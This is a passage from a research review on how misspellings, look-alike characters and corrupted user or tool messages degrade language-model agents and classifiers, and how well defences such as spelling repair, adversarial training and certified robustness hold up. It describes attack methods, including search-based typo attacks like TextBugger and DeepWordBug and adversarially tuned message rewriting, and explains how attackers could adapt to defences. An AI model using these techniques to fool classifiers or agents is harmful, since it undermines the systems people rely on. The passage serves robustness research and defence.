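Some of the benchmark's changes to tools also alter letters. In one condition, the list of tools gains an abbreviated name such as "mut_type.find" alongside "mutation_type.find", and the scoring program accepts only the abbreviated tool. The 21 models lost 44 to 69 points, but the details suggest that this isn't a severe weakness to altered names. When a user asked for the capital of Brazil, one model called "country_info.capital", which was still on the list, and the program marked it wrong because the accepted answer was "cou_info.cap". Such errors do not show that models can't read an abbreviation. The developers attribute them to a preference for familiar names over the information in the descriptions.

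The developers also combined a misspelled request with a misleading tool description. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 6.9% with the misleading description, whether or not the request was misspelled. Typos could hardly have lowered such a low score, so the result is little evidence of whether the two problems make each other worse.

In another set of tests, the agent's first tool call returned an error message, and it had to recover on its next attempt. Accuracy fell by about 30 points on average. When the 3-billion-parameter model trained on clean data failed to recover, it made a wrong call in 53% of cases and stopped calling tools in the other 47%. The error messages were spelled correctly, so these failures reflect how agents handle errors.

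The scoring also affects these results. Qwen3-8B scored 66.8% after a message that the tool had timed out but 3.5% after a message that its credentials were invalid. The program rewards an agent for repeating the correct call in both cases. That is sensible after a timeout, but a competent agent might reasonably stop and tell the user if the credentials were invalid.

### Corrupted meaning in longer tasks

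*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in longer conversations. (This is not the group that attacked recommenders with TextSimu.) The tests used two benchmarks with simulated users, τ²-Bench and VitaBench, which cover customer service and everyday tasks such as ordering a delivery. They also used two sets of questions that require searching for several facts.

In their user conditions, messages may be ambiguous, contradict each other, contain irrelevant details, drift to another topic or test the limits of what the agent knows. In their tool conditions, results may be missing, incomplete, false, misleading or padded with irrelevant text. Neither set of conditions includes misspelling. AgentPerturb, the test by Xu and colleagues that removes or falsifies information, also has nothing comparable to ordinary typos.

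The corruption did involve a search, though not a search for letters. Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the messages and tuned its instructions to cause as much trouble as possible for a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3. If $\theta$ stands for the instructions, $G(x;\theta)$ for the rewritten version of message $x$, and $A$ for the reference agent, they looked for

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}\big(A, G(x;\theta)\big),$$

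where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much worse the agent does. Every rewritten task still had to be solvable. They then fixed the instructions and used them for all the agents, much as an attacker prepares misspellings on a surrogate model.

The table shows mean success rates, calculated from the published figures for 25 model settings (some models appear both with and without extended reasoning).

| Tasks | No corruption | Corrupted user messages | Corrupted tool results |
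|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 63.6% | 56.5% | 41.8% |
| VitaBench | 41.4% | 33.5% | 31.8% |
| Search questions | 36.4% | not tested | 29.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to corrupted tools than to corrupted user messages. The difference is large on τ²-Bench but less than two points on VitaBench. For example, GPT-5.2's score on τ²-Bench fell from 81% to 72% with corrupted user messages and to 61% with corrupted tools. On VitaBench, both kinds of corruption lowered its score from 53% to 45%.

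Their explanation is that an agent can often repair a confusing request from general knowledge, whereas a tool result may be its only evidence about the world. If a flight database returns the wrong departure time, the agent can't find the right one elsewhere in the conversation. This fits the earlier finding that typos do most harm when they destroy information available nowhere else. By the same reasoning, "delyaed" in a tool result should be much less harmful than a false "on time", but the experiment didn't test that.

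Wang and colleagues also found that, for most of the models they examined, corruption in the middle of a task did more harm than corruption near the beginning or end. They suggest that agents are cautious at first and have few choices left by the end, but in the middle may accept a false message and base their next steps on it. It is unknown whether typos also do more harm at that stage, since an agent that can read the misspelled word has no false belief to act on.

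In most of the settings, models that reasoned at length were proportionally less robust than those that did not. Wang and colleagues found cases in which a model treated a corrupted message as an important clue and built a plausible but wrong argument around it. These results concern corrupted meaning, so they don't establish whether extended reasoning helps with typos, for which the results on GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-8B were opposite.

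### Simulated users and real typists

How far these results apply to human users depends partly on how well programs imitate those users. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the typos for *AgentRobustBench*, sometimes broke its instructions by misspelling a technical term ("Polymorpism" in the gene request) or exceeding the limit of four typos (five in a request for a landscape architect). A language model judged whether the requests kept their meaning and gave them an average of 4.94 out of 5, but a model that is good at reading typos may overestimate how easily others can read them.

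Wang and colleagues took their categories of user behaviour from large collections of real conversations with agents, so the kinds of difficulty are realistic. However, they tuned the rewriting to cause failures, so the severity may not be.

Corrupted messages also sometimes improved the results. On the delivery tasks, o3 completed 39% with normal messages and 56% when the user added irrelevant details. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, rose from 47% to 54%. The rewriting may have accidentally made some requests clearer, or the simulated user may have behaved differently in other ways. On the airline tasks, testing the limits of the agent's knowledge left the scores of all sixteen listed models unchanged to the decimal, which suggests that this condition had no effect there. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents may have seemed less sensitive to user messages than to tools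 because the user simulator was variable and hard to control.

When an agent notices a problem, what happens next also depends on the simulated user. The user in some of Xu and colleagues' tests is helpful, but a real customer might misunderstand a question, answer with another typo or give up. A simulation with a patient user may make agents look more robust than they would be in practice. A single-turn test probably makes them look less robust, because they can't ask questions.

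### Up to 25 answers to one misspelled question

Several agents can answer the same question and vote on the answer. In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) tested whether voting protects against altered questions. They used Agent Forest, which runs one model many times with different random choices and accepts the most common answer. They call each run an agent, but the runs never exchange messages.

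The study tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K and MultiArith (school arithmetic), the mathematics part of MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and MATH (competition problems). It collected 25 answers to each question and grouped them to simulate smaller votes. Every agent in a vote saw the same altered question.

The alterations came from three sources. One program inserted random punctuation marks, numbering 10%, 30% or 50% of the question's length. Another replaced words with misspellings from WikiTypo, a dictionary of spelling errors from Wikipedia's edit history. The third source was R²ATA, a benchmark by Gan and colleagues of typos found by search. The table shows mean accuracy over all models and problem sets, and its last row was calculated from the detailed results.

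| Agents | Clean | Punctuation 10% | Punctuation 30% | Punctuation 50% | WikiTypo | R²ATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 65.2% | 60.6% | 66.9% |
| 5 | 76.0% | 74.1% | 73.0% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 73.6% |
| 10 | 78.9% | 76.9% | 75.8% | 74.7% | 70.2% | 76.3% |
| 25 | 80.8% | 78.9% | 77.8% | 76.4% | 72.1% | 78.3% |

Voting helped in every condition, and most of the gain came from going from one agent to five. It helped about as much on clean questions as on altered ones, so the gap between them did not close. With WikiTypo, the gap was 8.2 points for one agent and 8.7 for 25, and with R²ATA it was 1.9 points for one agent and 2.5 for 25.

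Alavi and colleagues' claim that five to ten agents largely neutralise the effect of the punctuation holds only when several agents on altered questions are compared with a single agent on clean ones. With equal numbers of agents, the gap for the heaviest punctuation grew from 3.6 points to 4.4. Equal numbers make the fairer comparison, because anyone who can get 25 answers to an altered question could also get 25 to a clean one.

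The attack success rate also changed little with more agents. With WikiTypo, it typically stayed above 10% even with 25 agents. The performance drop rate, calculated from the table, was 11.9% with one agent, 11.3% with five, 11.0% with ten and 10.8% with 25. On GSM8K, the attack success rate fell as the number of agents rose. It was highest on MATH, where it hardly fell.

### What the WikiTypo results measure

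The WikiTypo figures probably overstate the harm done by ordinary misspelling. In one GSM8K problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, uses four to bake muffins and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18. In the altered version she "bakes muffins por heir friends every days Width four". The model took "four" as the number of muffins, subtracted only the three eggs she eats, and answered $26.

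Changing "with" to "Width" removed the clue that the four were eggs. A person who had never seen the problem might make the same mistake. The dictionary lists real errors, but typists rarely make them, and here they replaced almost every common word in the text. Several replacements are also real words with other meanings, such as "heir" for "her" and "dock" for "duck".

The losses behind the average differed greatly between problem sets. WikiTypo lowered a single agent's score by 19.0 points on GSM8K but barely changed it on MultiArith. With 25 agents, all six models answered every misspelled MultiArith problem correctly. WikiTypo caused a larger loss on GSM8K than on any other set, although Alavi and colleagues conclude that altered questions do less harm on the easier sets, GSM8K and MultiArith.

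Random punctuation can also alter the meaning of a mathematical question, so it isn't always as harmless there as a stray comma in a film review. In one MATH problem, the program put an exclamation mark beside the variable $k$, which could be read as a factorial, although most readers would ignore it in that sentence.

### Why a majority can make the damage worse

A vote corrects mistakes only if enough voters avoid them. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right with probability $p$. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

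$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}.$$

If five agents vote independently and each is right with probability $p = 0.6$, the majority is right 68% of the time. A misspelling that lowers each agent's accuracy by 20 points, to $p = 0.4$, lowers the majority's accuracy by more than 36 points, to 32%. The drop is larger with more agents. With 25, the majority's accuracy falls from about 85% to about 15%.

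Majority voting reduces the damage from a misspelling when the agents stay well above 50% accuracy. If a misspelling lowers the accuracy of each of five agents from 90% to 80%, the majority's accuracy falls only from 99% to 94%. Voting magnifies the damage when the misspelling pushes the agents below 50%.

Voting tolerates more errors when a question has many possible answers, because the wrong answers tend to differ from each other. The correct answer needs only more votes than any other single answer. This is how Mistral-7B, which solved 43% of clean GSM8K problems alone, could solve 73% by voting.

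The GSM8K results with WikiTypo fit this reasoning in part. The last column shows how the gap between clean and misspelled questions changed.

| Model | One agent: clean → misspelled | 25 agents: clean → misspelled | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% → 26.4% | 73.2% → 48.0% | 16.4 → 25.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% → 46.6% | 91.3% → 71.3% | 16.6 → 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9% → 57.3% | 93.0% → 72.2% | 24.6 → 20.8 |
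| Gemma-3-4B | 84.9% → 58.2% | 90.9% → 67.4% | 26.7 → 23.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.5% → 75.0% | 93.4% → 83.7% | 12.5 → 9.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.1% → 74.0% | 94.2% → 80.2% | 17.1 → 14.0 |

Voting widened the gap for the two weakest models and narrowed it for the other four. But if the agents had made independent errors, the gap for the strong models should have almost disappeared. Gemma-3-12B answered 74% of the misspelled questions correctly on its own. Twenty-five independent agents, each with a 74% chance of answering any question correctly, would produce a correct majority more than 99% of the time, but the actual vote was right on only 80% of the questions.

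The agents' errors therefore coincided. On some questions, most of the agents that answered incorrectly must have given the same wrong answer, or too few agents answered correctly for the vote to succeed. This also happens on clean text, because some problems are too hard for the model. With Gemma-3-12B, however, the vote failed on about 6% of the clean problems and 20% of the misspelled ones, so there were many more questions on which repeated attempts did not help when the text was misspelled.

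Alavi and colleagues attribute this to a shared bias. All the agents are copies of the same model and read the same damaged text, so they tend to misunderstand it in the same way. The researchers did not measure how often the wrong answers matched, but the duck problem shows how they could. If the text no longer makes clear that four eggs went into the muffins, every copy could easily answer $26. A group of different models might disagree more often, though they would still be reading the same damaged question.

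The result would probably be different if each agent received a copy with different typos. Suppose each copy has a 20% chance of losing an essential fact, and an agent answers correctly if, and only if, it has that fact. If five agents share one copy, the group fails 20% of the time. If each has a separate copy, a majority vote fails only when at least three copies lose the fact, which happens about 6% of the time. Researchers therefore have to specify whether the simulation damages the message before or after copying it to the agents.

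### Corrupted messages between agents

No published study seems to have run DeepWordBug or TextBugger on both the inputs and the outputs of agents in the same simulation. The voting experiment doesn't show how agents respond to each other's corrupted messages, because its agents never read each other's answers. Agents that did could spread a mistake, or they could notice it and ask for a correction.

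An experiment that altered agents' actions rather than their messages would not fill the gap either. In the Stag Hunt, for example, players gain most by cooperating but can each get a smaller, safer reward alone. Reversing one player's decision to cooperate can change the outcome even if every player understood every message.

A misspelling passed between agents could disappear, persist or become a more serious error. If an agent writes "cancle the shipment", the next one will probably understand and may correct the spelling when it passes the instruction on. A misspelled name or reference number is riskier because the receiving agent may copy it exactly or "correct" it to a different customer's. After a wrong correction, nobody further along can see that anything was wrong.

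A small chance of error at each handover adds up over a long chain of agents. If each handover has an independent 2% chance of destroying an essential detail, and no agent recovers it, a message loses the detail about 18% of the time over ten handovers ($1 - 0.98^{10}$). The rate would be lower if agents could check with the sender or look up the original request. No existing measurement gives these probabilities for DeepWordBug or TextBugger, because an attack's success rate against a classifier doesn't show how often an agent would lose a detail, repair it or pass it on.

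### Errors that reach the final judge

The judge at the end of a simulation may be a language model or an ordinary program. A language model can often read a misspelled answer but may mark it down for its spelling, as the experiments with students' answers suggest. A program that compares exact strings does not grade style, but one wrong letter in a tool's name can turn a success into a failure.

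Both kinds of program described above accept some variation in the text they process. The scoring program in *AgentRobustBench* recognises several formats for a tool call before it checks the name and settings. Alavi and colleagues used a program that looks for the final number, removes formatting and converts number words to digits. It would probably still find the right number if someone misspelled "therefore" in the explanation, but it could miss a correct answer if an edit changed the number itself or damaged the marker that introduces it.

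In both studies, the researchers altered only what the agents read, so any misspellings in the answers came from the agents. If researchers also altered the answers before scoring, a lower score could mean that the agents did the task badly or that the judge misread a good answer. Keeping an unaltered copy of each answer and scoring both versions would separate these two causes.

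## How well defences against misspellings work

A defence can correct the text before the model reads it, make the model less sensitive to misspellings, or combine many answers so that a limited number of edits provably can't change the result. Defences are hard to test fairly because an attacker can adapt to them. In a *fixed test*, researchers prepare misspelled texts against the undefended model and give the same texts to the defended one. In a *re-run test*, they run the attack again with the defence in place. For example, five different misspellings might each make a classifier fail on a review, and the attack stops at the first one it finds. A defence that neutralises only that misspelling passes the fixed test, but a re-run attack could find one of the other four.

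### Correcting the spelling

Li and colleagues ran texts altered by TextBugger and DeepWordBug through Microsoft's context-aware spelling checker, then gave the corrected texts to the classifiers. The table shows attack success rates before and after correction.

| System and texts | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, film reviews | 100.0% → 20.8% | 68.1% → 9.8% |
| Microsoft, film reviews | 100.0% → 32.2% | 56.3% → 15.9% |
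| Google, film reviews | 70.1% → 22.2% | 43.6% → 15.9% |
| IBM, abusive comments | 61.8% → 14.8% | 9.1% → 4.3% |
| Perspective, abusive comments | 60.1% → 35.6% | 33.5% → 16.5% |
| Aylien, abusive comments | 68.4% → 42.7% | 53.1% → 30.4% |

In film reviews, the spelling checker was best at repairing inserted spaces, and in comments it was best at restoring deleted letters. It repaired fewer than 40% of the swapped letters in comments. It reversed fewer than 10% of TextBugger's whole-word replacements, which are correctly spelled and therefore hard for a spelling checker to detect. This partly explains why TextBugger still succeeded more often than DeepWordBug after correction.

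The attacks seem to have produced these texts before the checker was added, so the texts were not adapted to it. Li and colleagues note that an attacker could respond by replacing more words or swapping more letters in comments. An attack re-run against the checker would make such changes automatically. TextBugger already compares five versions of each word, so it would keep whichever version still worked after correction.

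Newer correctors, such as the 2019 one by Pruthi and colleagues, use a trained model to guess each intended word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that these correctors work only if the attacker follows strict rules, such as never adding or removing a space. Relaxing a single rule could raise the attack success rate from 0.96% to 98.09%. A corrector that handles one word at a time cannot properly fix "wea k", because neither piece on its own is a misspelling of "weak".

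### Converting look-alike characters

Character normalization replaces unusual characters with standard ones and removes invisible characters. It needs no model and takes very little compute. The standard Unicode procedure turns wide letters into ordinary ones but leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged, so a developer also needs a table of look-alikes from different alphabets. In the trading simulation by Rizvani and colleagues, such a table would probably have restored most of the company names that the program failed to match, because the attack changed nothing else in those headlines.

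Normalization, which uses a table to replace lookalike characters, has to be selective. Turning every Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one would corrupt genuine Russian text, and turning every zero into an "o" would corrupt prices. A safer rule converts a character only when it comes from a different alphabet than the rest of the word. An attacker who knows the rule can switch to ordinary typos, which normalization doesn't correct.

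### Asking a language model to repair the text

A language model can also correct an instruction before it is used. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, compared this method with other defences on Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large. They used six instructions for each of three classification tasks: judging grammar, judging sentiment, and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. A search based on TextAttack damaged the instructions as much as it could, producing phrases such as "Evaluane the sentiment" and "clahsify it". The table gives the average performance drop rate, with TextFooler's word replacements for comparison.

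| Defence | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.077 | 0.174 |
| Repair, one pass | 0.016 | 0.130 |
| Repair, up to five passes | 0.015 | 0.125 |
| Repeated repair by a model trained for it | 0.030 | 0.072 |
| Majority vote over several repaired versions | 0.037 | 0.130 |
| Aligned representations | 0.053 | 0.113 |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.110 | 0.182 |

Repairing the text once, with a few examples in the prompt, recovered about four-fifths of the performance lost to misspellings. Agrawal and colleagues rank the specially trained repair model as the best method overall, but that ranking combines both attacks, and the model without special training did better on misspellings alone.

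Representation alignment trains the model so that its internal state for a damaged instruction resembles its state for the clean one. Perplexity smoothing hides important words one at a time, has another model fill each gap, and keeps the most predictable versions of the instruction. Perplexity smoothing made the results worse, probably because hiding a misspelling such as "clahsify" discards the letters that show which word the writer meant, and the most predictable replacement may be a different word.

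None of the methods noticeably affected accuracy when the instruction was clean. Repairing an instruction also adds little overhead, because an operator can correct it once and reuse it for every sample. Correcting users' messages would take an extra call for each message.

The test used the same damaged instructions for every defence, without adapting them to each one. An attacker who could query the whole system could look for misspellings that the repairer changes to the wrong word, such as "cuasal", which could stand for "causal" or "casual".

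### When a correction does damage

Correction can also corrupt text that was already right. "Jhon" is a common given name in Colombia, and a booking agent that changes it to "John" may find the wrong customer or none. The standard name of one HTTP header is "Referer", a misspelling that became official, and a program that sends "Referrer" instead may not work. In northern English dialect, "there's nowt wrong with it" means nothing is wrong, but changing "nowt" to "now" removes the negation.

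The tests above used reviews, comments and standard instructions, so they would reveal little of this harm. Average accuracy could also hide it, because the errors would fall mostly on people with unusual names or non-standard spelling. A system can limit the damage by leaving names, code and quotations unchanged and keeping the original text next to the correction, so that a later step can check the correction.

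### Training on misspelled text

In *adversarial training*, developers add altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. Li and colleagues added 2,000 texts altered by TextBugger to each of their datasets. On abusive comments, the share of altered texts that fooled the classifiers fell from 94.8% to 11.0% for an LSTM, from 82.5% to 15.4% for a convolutional network and from 92.3% to 27.6% for a linear classifier. Accuracy on unaltered comments rose by 1.6 percentage points for the LSTM and fell by about two for the other two classifiers.

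These rates are the share of already altered texts that the retrained classifiers still misclassified, so they too come from a fixed test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the defence needs many examples of the attack, which real attackers rarely publish, and that attackers can keep changing their settings.

Training on attacked text looks less effective when attacks are run again on the trained model. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on short film-review excerpts with up to four attacked versions of each, then ran TextBugger and two word-replacement attacks on the trained model. Adding more altered examples helped up to a point, but even the best version lost more than 58% of its accuracy on average across the three attacks. Li and colleagues used a different model and different texts, so the two results don't show exactly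 how much rerunning the attack matters.

Training against one kind of attack can also make another kind more effective. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that an existing adversarial training method, designed for attacks that replace whole tokens, raised the success rate of character-level attacks by 3.32 points.

### Removing the strongest direction

Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, called PuRe, that needs no attacked examples. In many language models, the vectors for a sentence's tokens lean strongly in one shared direction, which often reflects common words more than meaning. PuRe finds this direction for each sentence and removes it. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the token vectors and $v_1$ is the strongest direction, or *principal component*, the new matrix is

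$$X - (Xv_1)v_1^\top.$$

For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) both point mostly along the first axis. Removing that direction leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues suggest that spreading the vectors more evenly leaves fewer weak spots for an attack to exploit. PuRe then combines the tokens by applying a form of attention with no trainable parameters and averaging the results.

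The researchers re-ran TextAttack's version of TextBugger separately on each defended model. The table compares an ordinarily trained BERT with BERT using PuRe.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review excerpts (SST-2) | 92.1% → 90.9% | 30.4% → 47.2% |
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 85.6% → 85.6% | 24.9% → 40.1% |
| Customer reviews | 92.3% → 88.8% | 36.7% → 58.0% |
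| Subjective or objective sentences | 97.4% → 96.8% | 63.2% → 80.1% |
| Paraphrases | 84.4% → 82.2% | 3.3% → 16.3% |
| Relations between sentences | 86.9% → 84.3% | 26.4% → 38.5% |

Removing the principal component accounts for only part of the gain in accuracy under attack. On SST-2, that step alone raised accuracy from 30.4% to 35.2%. The attention step alone raised it to 40.2%, and the two together raised it to 47.2%.

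PuRe also calculates the principal component with a randomised method. On paraphrases, this gave an accuracy under attack of 16.3%, compared with 6.4% for an exact calculation. Wang and colleagues suggest that unpredictable results make the attacker's search harder. If so, an attacker might succeed more often by sending each candidate several times and averaging the scores. TextAttack's standard recipe doesn't do this, so the figures may overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about the defence.

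PuRe helped newer chatbot-style models less. On SST-2, a small Qwen2.5 model scored 34.7% under TextBugger with ordinary training and 34.3% with PuRe. Removing three principal components instead of one raised the PuRe score to 39.8%. Clean accuracy was 93.5% with ordinary training, 91.4% with one component removed and 91.2% with three. All the models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters. The defence requires retraining the model, so someone who only has access to a commercial chatbot can't use it.

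### Models that read characters

Misspellings can still fool a model that reads characters. DeepWordBug cut the accuracy of the character-reading Char-CNN almost in half in 2018, even though models that read characters or bytes have no word fragments for a typo to rearrange. Small units did help Li's watermark survive edits, but that does not show that they help a model read misspelled text correctly.

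In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained small convolutional networks that read one character at a time, using a method designed to limit the effect of each edit. Charmer still lowered one network's accuracy at classifying news topics from 74.8% to 62.2% with one edit, and to 46.5% with two. Reading characters therefore does not by itself make a model robust. The researchers also cite a 2021 benchmark on which transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, did poorly at classifying film reviews character by character.

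These were small classifiers, so the results are weak evidence of how a large language model trained on bytes would perform. A direct comparison would require training two large models on the same data, one with bytes and one with word fragments, and running the same search on both.

### Guaranteeing an answer within a given distance

A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is safe. A *certificate* does, within limits. It guarantees that every text within edit distance $r$ of the original receives the same label:

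$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') \le r.$$

The largest $r$ that a method can prove for a text is the text's *certified radius*. The simplest method is to try every possible edit. For the news items in the 2025 study, this meant checking up to 85,686 variants at distance 1, and the researchers found distance 2 too slow to check.

LipsLev avoids trying the variants by limiting how much each edit can change the classifier's scores. Let $g$ be the gap between the score of the chosen label and the next best one, and let $G$ be the most that one edit can change this gap. The label is safe for at least $\lfloor g/G \rfloor$ edits ($g/G$ rounded down). If the gap is 2.7 and each edit can change it by at most 1, two edits can reduce it to no less than 0.7, but three might reverse it, so the certified radius is 2.

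With ordinary training, the calculated $G$ was so large that the method certified nothing. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore scaled every layer of the network to keep $G$ at 1 or below. For each dataset, the table gives results for the version with the most guarantees at two edits. "Guaranteed" means the label was correct and provably stable.

| Texts | Clean accuracy | One edit: under Charmer / guaranteed | Two edits: under Charmer / guaranteed |
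|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 74.8% | 62.2% / 38.8% | 46.5% / 13.9% |
| Film-review excerpts | 69.7% | 45.3% / 18.7% | 26.1% / 1.8% |
| Full film reviews | 69.6% | 61.2% / 28.7% | 52.2% / 6.8% |
| Fake news (50 articles) | 98.0% | 92.0% / 91.3% | 79.3% / 75.3% |

The true robustness lies between the two figures in each pair, because Charmer may miss a harmful edit and the proof may not cover every safe text. When only one edit was allowed, checking every variant gave almost exactly Charmer's figures (for example, 62.1% for news topics). Charmer had therefore missed very little, and almost all of the gap came from safe texts that the proof did not cover.

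The method greatly reduces accuracy. In a separate comparison on film-review excerpts, ordinary training gave 86% to 89% accuracy and the scaled networks 63% to 67%. Always giving the same answer would score 56%. The guarantees are also narrow. Swapping two adjacent letters counts as two edits, so a radius of 1 doesn't cover "beuatiful". The method is very fast, but it doesn't apply to transformers or to models that read word fragments.

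### Guarantees from deleting words

Another kind of certificate works with any classifier, including transformers, but counts edits in words. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the technique for sequences in general and first applied it to detecting malware. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to classifying text into any number of categories. The system makes thousands of copies of a text, randomly deletes most of the words in each copy, classifies what is left and takes a vote.

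Suppose the system deletes each word of an e-mail with probability 0.9, "spam" gets at least 95% of the votes and "legitimate" at most 5%. If an attacker misspells five words, a copy contains none of them with probability $0.9^5$, or about 59%. Those copies are the same as they would have been without the attack, so at most 41% of the votes can change. "Spam" keeps at least 54%, "legitimate" gets at most 46%, and the label stands. With six misspelled words, up to 47% of the votes could change and "spam" could fall to 48%. The certified radius is therefore 5. In general, if $p$ is the deletion probability, $\mu_1$ the lowest plausible vote share of the winner and $\mu_2$ the highest plausible share of the runner-up,

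$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p\!\left(1 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}\right) \right\rfloor.$$

The proof also covers inserted and deleted words. Because the vote is only a sample, the guarantee holds with 95% confidence, not with certainty.

Huang and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa and reran DeepWordBug against the defended classifiers. The table compares the accuracy of the undefended classifier with that of one that deletes 90% of the words. The median radius is for the deletion rate that worked best on each dataset.

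| Texts | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under DeepWordBug | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 94.5% → 92.0% | 43.5% → 56.9% | 2 words |
| Film reviews | 94.8% → 87.9% | 30.0% → 49.9% | 2 words |
| Spam | 97.6% → 97.2% | 80.2% → 94.3% | 6 words |
| Unreliable news | 99.5% → 99.3% | 78.5% → 93.3% | 6 words |
| Satirical news | 95.5% → 93.2% | 61.4% → 81.8% | 8 words |

The method works best when the evidence is spread through a long text, as in spam, and worst when a single word can decide the answer, as in a film review. At a deletion rate of 90%, the formula cannot give a radius above 6, and at least half of the spam and unreliable-news texts reached that maximum. A misspelled word counts as one edit however many letters are wrong, while splitting a word with a space counts as two. An attacker who knows the radius can change more words than it covers. TextBugger typically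 changed more than two words in a film review, so the median guarantee for film reviews would not have covered most of its attacks.

The attack results may also slightly overstate how well the defence works. Huang and colleagues counted any attack that took more than ten minutes as a failure, and attacks on the defended classifier were slower because each prediction used 100 copies of the text. Certification required thousands of copies per text, which would take a lot of computation with a large model.

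The best deletion rate depends on the length of the text, since a short text may have almost nothing left after losing 90% of its words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the rate with length. This complicates the proof, because inserting or deleting a word also changes the deletion rate. On four text datasets, the median number of texts covered by a guarantee grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. Each additional word edit multiplies the number of possible texts by millions. In the *CERT-ED* results, a radius of 6 covered about $10^{38}$ texts and a radius of 8 about $10^{55}$. By that measure, an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to roughly four or five more edited words.

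A certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a wrong label can have a large certified radius. A classifier with a certified radius of 1 for "not good" must also give the same label to "now good", even though the meaning has changed. These methods also need a fixed set of labels, so they don't directly cover a chatbot's free-form answers.

### Training agents in noisy environments

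Agents can also learn to cope with imperfect messages during training. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on simulated customer-service and similar tasks. With their method, NoisyAgent, the agent attempts each task 64 times. In up to half of the attempts, a language model makes the user ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded, or makes a tool fail or return incomplete, misleading or redundant results. Training starts without noise. When the agent's success rate with a given type of noise is less than five points below its rate without it, the program makes that noise harder and more frequent.

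The researchers tested the agents on two parts of AgentNoiseBench and on the original, clean versions of the same tasks. The table shows average success rates over six kinds of task, calculated from the published figures. GSPO is the standard training method that NoisyAgent builds on.

| Model and training | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 19.3% | 14.9% |
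| Qwen3-8B, GSPO | 28.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, NoisyAgent | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, no further training | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, GSPO | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, NoisyAgent | 37.7% | 32.1% |

Noise lowered the success rate by about 23% after standard training and about 14% after NoisyAgent training. Agents trained with NoisyAgent also did slightly better on clean tasks. The gains depended on mixing clean and noisy attempts during training. On delivery tasks with noise, the 8-billion-parameter agent succeeded 21.5% of the time after mixed training, 13.3% when every training attempt was noisy, and 11.8% with no further training.

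The agents were tested on new tasks, but they had trained on most of the kinds of noise. Several researchers built both NoisyAgent and AgentNoiseBench, and the noise categories in the two largely overlap. The benchmark also includes users who drift off topic or test the limits of the agent's knowledge, which the training did not. But Chen and colleagues report combined scores for all types of noise, so the gains could come entirely from familiar kinds. Leaving one kind out of training and testing on it alone would show whether the agents also improve on unfamiliar noise.

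Neither the training nor the test included misspellings. Learning to question a suspicious tool result may not help an agent read "cancle my bokoing". Training on typos, as in *AgentRobustBench*, has so far produced only small and inconsistent gains.
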